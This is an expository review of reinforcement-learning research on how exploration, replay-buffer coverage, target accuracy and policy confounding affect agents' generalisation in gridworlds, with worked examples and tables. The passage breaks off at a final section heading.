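Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained and tested an agent in a 5 by 5 grid without inner walls. During training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and everything else stays the same. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while every other step gives a reward of −0.04.

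The best training route goes along the top row and takes four steps, for a return of 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. To follow it, an agent only needs to choose correctly in four cells. The best test route takes eight steps, for a return of 1.72, and requires correct choices in at least four more cells. A mistake in one of these cells can reduce the return to −10. The tested agent always takes its highest-valued action, so if that action leads into a wall, the agent repeats it until the episode ends after 250 steps.

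Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning. One explored with the ε-greedy rule. The other used an upper confidence bound (UCB), choosing the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( ln t / N(s, a) )

Here t is the total number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus for an action grows until the agent tries that action again.

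The researchers tried ten values of ε and ten of c, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each, and reported the value of each with the best average test return. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the UCB agent reliably followed the best route, with almost no variation between runs. The ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely, even though the researchers had chosen its ε using the test results.

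The best settings were extreme. The best ε was 0.9, so the ε-greedy agent took a random action 90% of the time. The best c was 45, which makes the UCB agent choose actions almost entirely to even out how often it has tried each one. After 10,000 steps, for example, an action tried 100 times gets a bonus of 13.7, and one tried 110 times gets 13.0. This difference of about 0.6 is larger than the largest gap between the correct values of two actions in any cell, which is 0.46. With these settings, the agent gathered its data with little regard for reward and used its value estimates mainly when the researchers tested it.

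### Why the lookup table matters

Both agents stored their values in a table, so updates on the top row could change the entries for the bottom left corner only by bootstrapping through the cells in between. Each agent also received its exact cell as input, so it had no features to learn. Since both agents also used the same update rule, the difference in their test results must come from the data they gathered.

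Jiang and colleagues conclude that exploration can improve generalisation "beyond representation learning", meaning that the benefit does not depend on the network learning better features. They support this with a known bound on the number of steps tabular Q-learning needs to make every estimate accurate. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of visits that the rarest state-action pair receives, so it doubles if the agent visits that pair half as often. An agent that keeps returning to the same corner visits the nearby cells most, so it can act perfectly there long before its estimates elsewhere are accurate.

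The bound concerns accurate values, but the experiment tested only whether the agent chose the right actions. The values were probably far from correct for both agents. The step size was 0.05/√t, so even if every episode had lasted 250 steps, the step sizes in a run would add up to only about 50. Divided evenly among the 96 state-action pairs, that is 0.52 each, enough to move an estimate about 40% of the way to a fixed target. The UCB agent could still act well because it only needed to rank the actions correctly.

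An agent can benefit from making better use of rare visits as well as from making more of them. Jiang and colleagues also tested a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, and Sarsa(λ), which learns Q-values but passes each reward back along the whole episode. Both explored in simple ways, yet from the test corner they did better than ε-greedy Q-learning, though worse than UCB. One-step Q-learning needs repeated visits to carry a reward back to a distant cell, whereas these methods can do it after one successful episode.

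A second experiment changed the environment's rules instead of the starting square. The agent trained in a 7 by 7 grid without wind, but in the test, wind had a 40% chance of pushing it two cells off course. UCB again did better than ε-greedy, although every method's results were worse and more variable than before.

### Reachable and unreachable states

In both of these grids, the agent could have visited every test state during training. Weltevrede and colleagues defined a state as reachable if some sequence of actions from one of the training starts has a non-zero chance of leading to it. A state may therefore be reachable even if the agent never visited it.

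In the four-rooms grid, the agent can change its position and heading but cannot move the walls or the goal. A test state is therefore reachable if its layout and goal appear together in a training context. States remain reachable when a test changes only the starting cell, but a new layout makes every state in the test episode unreachable.

The distinction matters because good performance on reachable tests has a simple guarantee. If a policy is optimal from every reachable state, it is also optimal on every reachable test. The proof has three steps:

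1. Suppose state A is reachable and some actions can lead from A to state B. The agent could first take the actions that lead to A and then those that lead to B. Each part has a non-zero chance of success, so the whole sequence does too, and B is reachable.
2. A reachable test starts in a reachable state. By the first step, every state the agent can get to from there is also reachable, so it cannot leave the reachable set during the test.
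3. The policy earns the highest possible return from every reachable state. The test start is one of these states, so the policy earns the highest possible return in the test.

An agent trained on a single task only has to act well on its own route, so it does not need such broad knowledge. In the reduced four-rooms grid, 40 training routes of ten steps each would pass through at most 400 of the roughly 6,200 reachable states, and a new starting cell could put the agent in any of the others.

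The proof does not require the agent to generalise in the usual sense. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy that had memorised the right action for every reachable state would pass every test on those states. It also argues that the reasoning of Jiang and colleagues applies mainly to such tests. There is no guarantee for unreachable states, and a policy that is perfect on every reachable state can fail completely when the walls change.

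### Five exploration schedules in four rooms

Weltevrede and colleagues then tested both cases with DQN in their 2023 study. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on 40 starting states, which differed in layout, goal, position and heading. The researchers varied only how quickly ε fell from 1 to 0.01. The replay buffer was large enough to keep every transition, including those from early exploration. The last column of the table follows from the ε schedules.

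| Steps over which ε fell | Share of random actions in the final buffer |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
| 200,000 | 21% |
| 300,000 | 31% |
| 500,000 | About 50% |

They ran each schedule with 100 random seeds. Since they could compute the best action in every reachable state, they also measured the share of those states in which the agent would act optimally.

The two test sets are matched in pairs. Each unreachable start has the same goal, position and heading as a reachable one but a new layout, so the sets differ only in their walls.

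All five schedules led to nearly the same return on the training tasks. Slower schedules, with more exploration, produced policies that were optimal in a larger share of the reachable states and earned higher returns on the reachable tests. The proof gives reason to expect this, although no agent had to be optimal everywhere to benefit. Returns on the unreachable tests also rose with exploration, which does not follow from the proof.

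The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, however long it took, and Weltevrede and colleagues did not discount the test returns. The average return is therefore the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal. An agent that took a long detour scored as well as one that took the shortest route, so the share of states in which the agent chose an optimal action is the stricter measure.

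The agents in this experiment had nearly equal training returns but performed differently on the new tasks, which also rules out better training performance as the cause. Jiang and colleagues note that better exploration can speed up learning on the training tasks, and that better training results alone may help an agent do better on new tasks.

### Sampling the buffer evenly

Exploration changes both which transitions are in the buffer and how often each appears. To test the effect of frequency, Weltevrede and colleagues changed how the agent drew its training batches. DQN normally samples every stored transition with equal probability, so state-action pairs on the agent's usual routes dominate the batches. The new version sampled every distinct state-action pair in the buffer with equal probability. Both versions used the slowest exploration schedule. Because sampling pairs equally slowed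 learning slightly, both trained for a million steps.

With ordinary sampling, test returns began to fall after 500,000 steps. By then exploration had almost stopped, and each new batch of routine data reduced the share of exploratory data in the buffer. With even sampling, test returns kept rising, and the agent finished with higher returns on both test sets than it did with ordinary sampling. It also acted optimally in more of the reachable states, but its return on the training tasks was slightly lower. Continued training on an agent's usual routes can therefore make it worse at new tasks, even when the buffer still contains useful data about other states.

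This result seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that uniform weights barely helped an agent learning from a replay buffer. One likely reason is that this version of four rooms is deterministic, so a single example of a rare state-action pair is enough to show its outcome. In Fu and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent sometimes slipped, so giving a rare pair extra weight also magnified the effect of an unlucky sample. They also measured returns on the training task, the one result that sampling pairs evenly did not improve here.

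### Freezing the learned features

Direct experience can't explain the gain on unreachable tests. Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that varied data had taught the network better features, and they tested this by freezing part of the network.

The original network has three convolutional layers, which process the map, followed by four fully connected layers. The researchers took agents trained with the fastest and slowest exploration schedules and froze their convolutional layers and first fully connected layer. They replaced the remaining layers with one new linear layer, which can only compute weighted sums of the frozen features.

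The new layer trained on intentionally narrow data. Its buffer started with routes from well-trained agents, and the agent could collect up to 4,000 more steps without deliberate exploration. If the benefit of broad data came only from the later layers, this retraining should have removed it.

The retrained agents quickly regained their original returns on the training tasks and on both test sets. Those with features from the slow schedule still did better on new tasks than those with features from the fast one. When the researchers froze only the convolutional layers and retrained the first fully connected layer too, the agents did not recover as quickly, even on the training tasks. The features that mattered were therefore in the first fully connected layer, and an agent could keep the benefit of those features while learning its final action values from narrow data.

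With the smaller network from the retraining experiment, all the agents did better on new tasks, and the advantage of broad data shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that the smaller network overfitted less. They consider the larger network more realistic because designers rarely know in advance how much capacity a problem needs.

### Does exploration help through data or through features?

Weltevrede and colleagues traced the benefit of exploration in their own agents to learned features. They write that this seems to contrast with an earlier version of the work by Jiang and colleagues, which found a benefit that does not depend on learned features. However, the two experiments can answer different questions.

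The experiment on the 5 by 5 grid shows that better data alone can be enough to improve test performance when the test states are reachable. Better features cannot explain the result, because the agent uses a table, which has no features. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't measure how much of a neural network's improvement comes from its features.

The improvement on unreachable tests must come from parameters that the old and new states share. A table has no shared parameters, so its entries for a new layout would keep their initial values however thoroughly the agent explored the old layouts. The frozen-layer experiment shows that the useful sharing happens fairly early in the network and persists when the final layer learns from narrow data.

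The frozen-layer result is harder to interpret on reachable tests because the agents with broad data had already trained on many of the test states. Their frozen features may represent walls and doorways in a generally useful way, but they may also store much of the answer for those particular states. A new linear layer could recover good behaviour in either case, so the experiment shows that the benefit lies in the features but not whether those features are general or memorised.

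The two explanations are therefore compatible. Exploration gives an agent direct evidence about reachable states, and if the agent uses a neural network, exploration can also improve the features it uses in every state. Jiang and colleagues expect both effects in deep reinforcement learning. They used an ensemble of value estimates to extend their approach to the Procgen and Crafter games.

Training a table-based agent on the same 40 starts with the same five schedules could separate the effects. With about 6,200 states, a table is feasible. If the table-based agent did better on the reachable tests with more exploration, the improvement would show the effect of the data alone. The difference between the table and the network would show how much shared parameters help or hurt.

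It remains unclear why training on more reachable states should produce features that work with new walls. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the extra states act like additional, slightly altered training examples, which break accidental links between a context and the best action. If an agent's usual route through one layout is almost all forward moves, the network could learn to go forward whenever it recognises that layout. Training from other positions in the same layout would make this shortcut fail, so the network would have to use the positions of the walls and the goal instead.

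## Experiments that separate the states covered from the accuracy of their values

If extra states work like additional training examples, the accuracy of their labels should matter. In DQN, the label is the target value, which is often wrong for states off the agent's usual routes. Weltevrede and colleagues examined this problem in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026).

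### Better results with less accurate values

The researchers trained DQN in a four-rooms gridworld with and without a small share of random transitions in its replay buffer, using 20 random seeds. The random transitions hardly changed the agent's return on the training tasks. They slightly raised its return on tasks with new layouts, even though they also raised its value error, averaged over all states in the training contexts.

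Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Training on extra states weakens accidental correlations between what the agent sees and what it should do, but wrong targets create new ones, because the network can fit those targets only by relying on details irrelevant to the task. The first effect seems to have been slightly stronger in this experiment. If the explanation is right, the same extra states with accurate targets should help more.

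### Why exploratory steps get wrong targets

The corridor shows how the errors arise. Suppose the agent knows the route from cell 3 to the goal and has never left it. An experimenter then adds a random transition to its buffer, a step left from cell 2 to cell 1. The target for this step is 0.9 times the agent's estimate of the value of cell 1. The buffer contains no step that starts in cell 1, so that estimate is a guess. If the guess is 0.3, the agent trains towards 0.27, while the correct target is 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.66.

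A step right from cell 1 would help only if the estimate for cell 2 were accurate, which requires a step right from cell 2. An accurate value therefore requires an unbroken chain of good actions leading to states whose values are already accurate, and scattered random steps rarely provide one. In four rooms, where the agent has three actions, a state might be five steps from the nearest well-travelled route, with a single best action at each step. If the buffer holds one random transition from each of the five states on the way, the chance that all five record the best action is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243.

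An agent that starts in cell 1 and heads for the goal records exactly the steps it needs, and the correct values then spread back from the goal.

### A cross with coloured backgrounds

Weltevrede and colleagues built a small cross-shaped grid to show how extra states can break an accidental link. The agent starts at the end of one arm and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the centre, which ends the episode. The four training contexts each have a different starting arm and background colour (blue, green, red or magenta). The agent sees the whole grid as a tiny colour image. It can also step directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next. Without this shortcut it could never visit the other arms, because the only other route is through the centre.

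In the blue context the agent starts at the top, so the best action is always "down". Each of the other colours goes with one of the other three directions. An agent could therefore solve all four training tasks by learning one action per colour and ignoring its position.

The rule of choosing an action by background colour fails once the data include every reachable state. When the background is blue, the agent may be in any of the four arms, and "down" is correct in only one of them. Each colour appears equally often with each correct direction, so colour doesn't help predict the best action, which the agent's position always determines.

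The test contexts have the same four starting positions as the training tasks but a white background, so agents cannot reach them during training. The researchers trained PPO agents for 50,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Once an ordinary PPO agent has solved the training tasks, it visits almost no states outside the four best routes. These agents learned the training tasks almost perfectly but did not reliably reach the centre on a white background. A second group of agents took up to eight random actions at the start of each episode. They learned more slowly but reached a similar training return and did significantly better on the white background.

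This comparison varies the states the agents train on but not the accuracy of their targets. The researchers discuss wrong targets in the cross only as a thought experiment. If a bad target makes "left" look best at the top of the blue grid, the colour alone still doesn't predict the action, which is an improvement. But to fit the bad target, the network has to learn a special rule for blue and top together, and such rules may interfere when the background is white.

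### How Explore-Go works

The second group of PPO agents used Explore-Go, a method meant to provide both broad coverage and accurate targets. Each training episode has these steps:

1. Draw a whole number k at random between 0 and a maximum K.
2. For the first k steps, follow a policy that explores and ignores the reward.
3. Keep these steps out of the main agent's training data.
4. Treat the state in which the exploring stops as the start of the episode. From there the main agent acts as it normally would, including its usual exploration.
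5. Train the main agent on the steps it took itself.

In tests the agent starts directly from the given state, without the exploring phase.

The random length spreads the starting states more evenly, since some episodes begin near the original start and others far from it. The main agent tries to reach the goal from each new start, so its data contain the sequences of good actions needed to learn accurate values. The method also suits PPO, which cannot learn properly from another policy's steps, because it changes only the starting states of the episodes PPO trains on.

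In four rooms, the exploring policy follows a bonus of 1/√N(s, a), which favors rarely tried actions. The agent receives this bonus only the first time it takes an action in a given state during an episode. The DQN version keeps the bonus out of Q by learning the expected future bonus in a separate function, U. The exploring policy takes the action with the highest U, while the main agent takes the action with the highest Q + βU, where β sets how strongly the main agent explores. The PPO version trains a separate exploring agent on the steps that the main agent discards.

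Explore-Go's main agent does not learn from the exploring phase, which lasts 25 steps on average when K = 50. If the main agent then needs 15 steps to reach the goal, it learns from only 15 of every 40 steps. Weltevrede and colleagues included the exploring steps when they compared methods, so Explore-Go had to do better with less training data. Its results depended little on K, except that they got worse when K was very small or very large. The researchers also tested the method in a first-person maze and on simulated robots.

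### Four ways to explore the same maze

In the main comparison, agents trained on 200 four-rooms contexts and were tested on 200 unreachable ones. Each test context had its own doorway arrangement not seen in training, as well as a new goal and starting position. Training lasted 8 million steps, with 20 random seeds.

Explore-Go raised the return on the new tasks when combined with either DQN or PPO, even though the PPO version had a lower return on the training tasks. The researchers then compared the DQN version with three other DQN agents. The first used a small exploration bonus, with β = 0.01, and the second used a bonus fifty times as large. The third used temporally equalised exploration (TEE), a component of the method that Jiang and colleagues designed for larger games. With TEE, many copies of the agent run in parallel, each with a different β, and they explore throughout training.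 This experiment used 50 copies with β between 0.03 and 0.45, so even the least exploratory copy had about three times the bonus of the first agent.

| Agent | States and actions covered | Value error | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, small bonus | Narrower buffer than Explore-Go | Higher than Explore-Go | Lower than Explore-Go |
| DQN, large bonus | More pairs tried and a more varied buffer than with the small bonus | No better than with the small bonus | Lower than Explore-Go |
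| TEE | More pairs tried than Explore-Go | Much higher than Explore-Go, falling slowly to about the level of small-bonus DQN | Lower than Explore-Go |
| Explore-Go | More varied buffer than small-bonus DQN | Lowest | Highest |

The coverage column combines two measurements: the share of reachable state-action pairs that the agent had tried at any point in training, and the share of reachable states in its buffer at a given moment. These can differ widely in the new study because the buffer held only the latest 500,000 steps. The small-bonus agent, for example, took many random actions in its first million steps, but none of that data remained in the buffer by step 1.5 million. In the group's 2023 study, the buffer kept every step.

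TEE tried more of the state-action pairs than Explore-Go did, but its values were less accurate and it did worse on new tasks. Coverage alone therefore cannot explain how the methods ranked.

The researchers' search for settings also gave no sign that a stronger bonus would have helped ordinary DQN. They tried four values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5, and picked the combination of settings that did best on a separate set of unreachable contexts. That combination had the smallest bonus, though the search used only five seeds per combination. Explore-Go reused these settings, apart from K, so extra tuning is unlikely to explain its advantage.

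### Teleporting the agent to new starting states

In a master's thesis from the same university, *Investigation into the Effect of Replay Buffer Diversity on Generalizability*, Kaubek (2024) tested more directly whether varied starting states help. Kaubek trained DQN agents on 40 four-rooms contexts with 6,240 reachable states. One method "teleported" the agent at the start of an episode. It drew states from the replay buffer, picked the least familiar one according to RND, and moved the agent to that position without changing the walls or the goal. Teleporting requires control over the simulator, so Kaubek used it as an ideal case for judging more practical methods.

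| How the agent reaches its starting state | Different starting states in a run | Share of reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 40 | 0.6% |
| Exploring with a novelty bonus | 463 | 7.4% |
| A second agent steers towards an unfamiliar state | 1,889 | 30.3% |
| Exploring at random | 2,690 | 43.1% |
| Teleportation | 5,698 | 91.3% |

Over 50 seeds, teleportation lowered the return on the training tasks but significantly raised it on reachable and unreachable tests. Random exploration and the second agent also did significantly better than ordinary starts, and performed about equally well. The novelty bonus performed worse than expected. Across the methods, test returns were generally higher when the buffer held a wider variety of state-action pairs.

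The weak result for the novelty bonus seems odd, since Explore-Go uses a similar bonus successfully. Kaubek suspected that the bonus was poorly tuned or happened not to suit the maze. The fixed length of the exploring phase in the thesis may also have contributed. An agent that follows a bonus for the same number of steps every time may often stop in the same places. Explore-Go makes this less likely by varying the number of steps at random.

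All these methods let the agent head for the goal from its new start, so starting from more states probably also made the values more accurate. Kaubek measured returns, starting states and buffer variety but did not compare value errors, so the thesis's results can't separate the benefit of covering more states from that of more accurate values.

### Why the four-rooms results do not isolate accuracy

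Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not fully isolate or prove" the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Explore-Go simultaneously changes the starting states, the mix of states in the buffer, and the share of steps taken by a near-greedy policy. Any of these changes could affect the test return without making the values more accurate.

Low value error could also be a sign of good features rather than the cause of better performance in new layouts. An agent that happens to learn features that represent walls and doorways well will estimate values more accurately in rarely visited training states, and it will also cope better with new layouts. In that case, reducing value error by other means might not improve performance in new layouts.

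The best evidence for the researchers' account comes from putting the exploring steps back into the Explore-Go agent's buffer, which raised the value error and lowered the return on new tasks. Similar data, from random transitions, had slightly helped ordinary DQN. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary DQN lacked coverage, while Explore-Go already had it, so the extra states added little except bad targets.

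But the extra steps also pushed some of the main agent's own steps out of the buffer, which has a fixed size. In the example with 25 exploring steps and 15 others, the exploring steps would fill more than 60% of the buffer. The agent may have done worse partly because it had fewer useful examples.

### An experiment that would isolate it

A cleaner test would keep the states fixed and change only their targets. In four rooms, an experimenter could do this with a fixed dataset and targets based on the exact Q*, which would remove both bootstrapping and the agent's influence on its own data. The experimenter would train identical networks in four ways and test them all on new layouts:

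| Network | States in the data | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| A | The best routes only | Correct |
| B | All reachable states | Correct |
| C | All reachable states | Correct values plus the errors from an actual DQN run |
| D | All reachable states | Correct values plus one error per state, the same for every action |

The difference between A and B would measure how much coverage helps when every target is accurate, and the difference between B and C would measure how much inaccurate targets hurt performance when the states are the same. If C did no worse than B, value error would not explain TEE's limited performance.

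Network D would help explain any harm from training on wrong values. Its training values have the same amount added to every action in a state, which makes them wrong but leaves the best action unchanged. If D did as well as B, only errors that change the ranking of actions would matter. If D did worse, that would support the claim that a network learns misleading features when it has to fit wrong values. The errors should come from a real run, because random noise is probably harder for a network to fit and might do a different kind of damage.

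Fu and colleagues trained networks on exact targets for every state-action pair, but they measured returns on the training task, where the proposed trade-off might not appear.

### Copying a policy onto broader data

Work on policy distillation comes close to this design, although it uses actions in place of values. In distillation, a new "student" network learns to reproduce a trained "teacher". The teacher can supply a target for any state, however the agent got there, so the experimenter can broaden the data without bootstrapping. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for tasks that are rotated copies of one another, or related by some similar symmetry:

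loss on new tasks ≤ A × (κB + C/√M)

M is the number of students whose outputs the experimenter averages. κ measures how far a test rotation can be from the nearest training rotation, and A, B and C depend on the task, the network and the data. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a teacher that acts optimally in the training tasks, so it describes what broader data can achieve when the labels are correct.

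Another experiment checked the result with ordinary networks on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The training tasks placed the arm at a few angles around the target, and the test tasks used any angle. For points in a plane, κ is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the largest possible angle between a test position and the nearest training position.

| Training angles | κ | Training return | Test return |
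|---|---|---|---|
| 2, spaced 180° apart | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4, spaced 90° apart | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8, spaced 45° apart | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

With four angles, averaging 100 students instead of using one raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.98.

These extra angles are new tasks, but adding states from the same tasks can also help. In a harder version, the four training contexts also differed in the arm's starting pose. Adding the teacher's movements from random poses in the same four contexts raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.49.

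In four rooms, the teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go. It had a return of 0.92 on the training tasks and 0.74 on new ones. The researchers trained students on three datasets:

- The teacher's own routes from the original starts.
- The teacher's routes from the varied starts that Explore-Go produces.
- An equal mix of the teacher's original routes and the wanderings of an agent that only explores.

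Both broader datasets led to significantly higher returns on new tasks than the original routes did. Ten students trained on the Explore-Go data did significantly better than the teacher when their outputs were averaged. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

The mixed dataset allows a comparison between good and bad labels. In distillation, the targets are the teacher's action probabilities, even in states that only the exploring agent visited. In behaviour cloning, the target is the action recorded in the data, so about half of the labels come from an agent that ignores the goal.

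| Training on the mixed data | Training tasks, ten students | New tasks, one student | New tasks, ten students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With the same mix of states, both groups of ten solved the training tasks almost equally well, but the cloned group failed on most of the new tasks. Cloning worked much better on the Explore-Go data, where the teacher chose every action, so the main reason for the failure is unlikely to be that cloning gives a student less information per state (one action instead of a full set of probabilities).

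The comparison is strong evidence that broad coverage helps little when the labels are bad enough. It is weaker evidence about DQN, because DQN's bootstrapped targets are usually less misleading than the actions of an agent that never seeks the goal. Weltevrede and colleagues also explain the cloned students' failure more simply, as the result of learning to imitate a mixture of two policies. Most of the examples on a familiar route come from the teacher, but in a new layout a student may act more like the explorer, whose return was zero.

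## Experiments that move a trained agent off its usual path

An agent can fail even in the maze it trained in. Most of the tests so far changed the walls or the goal, so a poor result might only mean that the agent could not handle a new layout. Other experiments keep the task almost the same but, after normal training, force the agent to take a detour or start somewhere else. The agent meets only states it could have reached during training, and it may have visited some of them early on.

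Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call success in such a test out-of-trajectory generalisation. They illustrate failure with an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, a robot sent for coffee goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead.

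The printer room is linked to an order for copies only because the robot never goes there for any other reason. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, a spurious correlation between observations and outcomes that lasts only while the agent keeps following the same policy. In studies of agents that pursue the wrong goal, experimenters often introduce such a correlation deliberately, but here the agent's own behavior produces it.

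### A signal the agent learns to forget

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal in its first cell and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its recent observations, so it can remember the colour.

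One efficient policy is to go up after a green signal and follow the upper path to the green goal, or go down after a purple signal and follow the lower path to the purple goal. After the first move, an agent on the upper path must have seen green, so it can choose every later move from its location alone without losing any reward. This works only because the two routes don't overlap. If the agent used equally short routes that shared some cells, it would still need to remember the signal in those cells.

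The agent might forget the signal because training no longer favors remembering it once the agent has settled on its two routes. Suppose the signal was green on a share q of the agent's visits to the upper path. An agent that ignores the signal and always continues to the green goal gets a reward of 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, an average of 2q − 1. An agent that remembers the signal can always get 1, minus any reward lost to extra steps, so remembering adds at most 2(1 − q) to the average. If the agent moves at random, q is about a half and remembering adds up to 1. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, q is 1 and remembering adds nothing.

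In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze pushed the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa. The agent could have made the same moves in the original maze, but PPO agents that had learned the task could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping.

These agents learned what the signal meant, then partly forgot it. Suau and colleagues gave the network the same recent observations twice, once with the colour switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the end of the route. By 100,000 steps, the effect there had disappeared, and the colour mattered only for the first move. An agent with a lookup table would not forget in this way, because following the green route never changes the entries for purple.

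### Observing a location and setting it

The formal definition of policy confounding distinguishes observing a fact from bringing it about. If we only watch the settled agent, its reward at the green goal is always 1. If we place the agent there ourselves, the signal could have been either colour, so the reward could be 1 or −1. Statisticians write this second case with the do-operator, where do(X) means that someone has set X.

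Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's network uses. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the predictions of the next state differ in the same way. Rπ is the expected reward. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits, while the right side covers every state that looks the same to the network. In the maze, Φ(s) is the location, and the two sides differ at the green goal.

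An agent's value estimates can be exactly right in every state it visits and badly wrong in states that differ from those only in a variable it has learned to ignore. Suau and colleagues prove that if an agent can predict rewards and next states along its usual path from fewer inputs than the whole task requires, policy confounding must be the cause.

Confounding can also lead an agent to rely on something irrelevant. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same steps in a maze without slips, its position can be determined from the step count alone. The agent could then choose every move from the step count, but after a single slip, the count would no longer match its position for any later move.

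### PPO and DQN in three gridworlds

Suau and colleagues built two more gridworlds in which an agent can safely ignore something important as long as it keeps to its route.

| Gridworld | What the agent needs to know | Why it can ignore this on its usual route | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Its location reveals the colour | Ice pushes it onto the other path |
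| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | It always has the key by the time it nears the door | It starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Whether it is in the top or bottom row | It never leaves the top row | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |

In Key2Door the agent must remember where it has been, because it cannot see whether it is carrying the key. Policy confounding does not require a memory task, however, since it also occurs in Diversion, where the agent sees its row and column at every step.

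The results are averages over ten random seeds. In all three gridworlds, PPO's test returns rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN, with a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions, still acted optimally in both the training and test versions long after its policy had converged.

PPO and DQN differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. Changing only the size of DQN's buffer is a better test. When the researchers cut it to 10,000 transitions, test returns in the Frozen T-Maze declined after the early exploration, and results were similar in the other two gridworlds. DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so the small buffer had lost all its exploratory data by step 30,000. The large buffer would keep that data until step 100,000, so it might only postpone the decline in a longer run.

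Continued exploration also helped. With the small buffer, DQN could still cope with the ice if ε stayed at 0.1 instead of falling to zero. PPO's test performance no longer declined when a random action replaced the agent's chosen one 20% of the time. Over eight steps, an agent trained this way has an 83% chance of at least one random action, so it often has to recover from a detour.

### Why noise did not help in Key2Door

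The same changes helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door, probably because random actions rarely produce the situation the test requires. In Key2Door, the agent starts near the key, so it would have to wander along most of the corridor without picking up the key. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, one or two wrong moves put the agent on the other path.

Figures from *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) support this explanation. They are for a slightly different version of Key2Door with two actions, left and right. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones makes the agent take the wrong action 10% of the time, since half of the random choices are right by chance. At that error rate, the agent has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell beside the door. Even an agent that always moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits there.

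More noise would create more useful examples, but it can also change the task. For instance, if falling off a cliff carries a large penalty, the best route for an agent that often slips may be well away from the edge, even though the route along the edge is the shortest.

Another option is to train the agent to vary its route as a whole. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained agents in gridworlds with a version of PPO that scores routes in groups of four. A group's score is its average return multiplied by a measure of how much its routes differ, so four successful routes score higher if they pass through different parts of the grid than if they are identical. The resulting agents coped better with large changes to their starting states. The method also restarts the agent several times from states partway along its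 routes, so it needs a simulator that can be reset to those states.

### How the advantage function can weaken false correlations

PPO and other policy-gradient methods scale each update by how well the action turned out. One measure of this is the action's value, Q. Another is its advantage, which is how much better the action was than the average for that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Researchers usually prefer the advantage because it makes updates less noisy. Suau argues that it also weakens policy confounding, and uses Key2Door to show why. In this version the agent can see whether it has the key, but suppose its network uses only its location. V is then an average over all visits to that location, with or without the key, and the advantage can be written as

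A(s, a) = (1 − P) × [ Q(s, a) − Q_rest ]

P is the share of visits to that location in which this combination of state and action occurs, and Q_rest is the average value of the other combinations. The first factor gets smaller as the combination becomes more common.

The table shows the result in the cell beside the door, where moving right opens the door if the agent has the key.

| How often the policy picks the best action | Visits on which the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key (Q = 1) | Advantage of moving right without it (Q = 0) |
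|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the combination "has the key and moves right" makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of visits, and the other combinations have an average value of 0.477. The advantage is therefore 0.584 × 0.523 = 0.305.

When an agent is trained on Q, each update after it opens the door pushes it towards "right" with the same strength, however routine this has become. When it moves right without the key, Q is 0, so the agent makes no adjustment. If the agent is trained on the advantage instead, a routine success has almost no effect, while a rare failure leads to a large correction that pushes the network to take the key into account.

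Suau tested this in all three gridworlds with PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, using ten random seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q did poorly in the test versions. Switching the key or signal in the network's input also affected agents trained on advantages more than those trained on Q.

Reweighting may not be the whole explanation. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on Q settled on one route for each colour, but agents trained on advantages kept using several equally good routes. Their location therefore remained a less reliable guide to the colour, which they still needed to remember. Training on advantages may have helped mainly by keeping the training data varied, but the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the change in update size.

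### Why exact gradients would show no benefit

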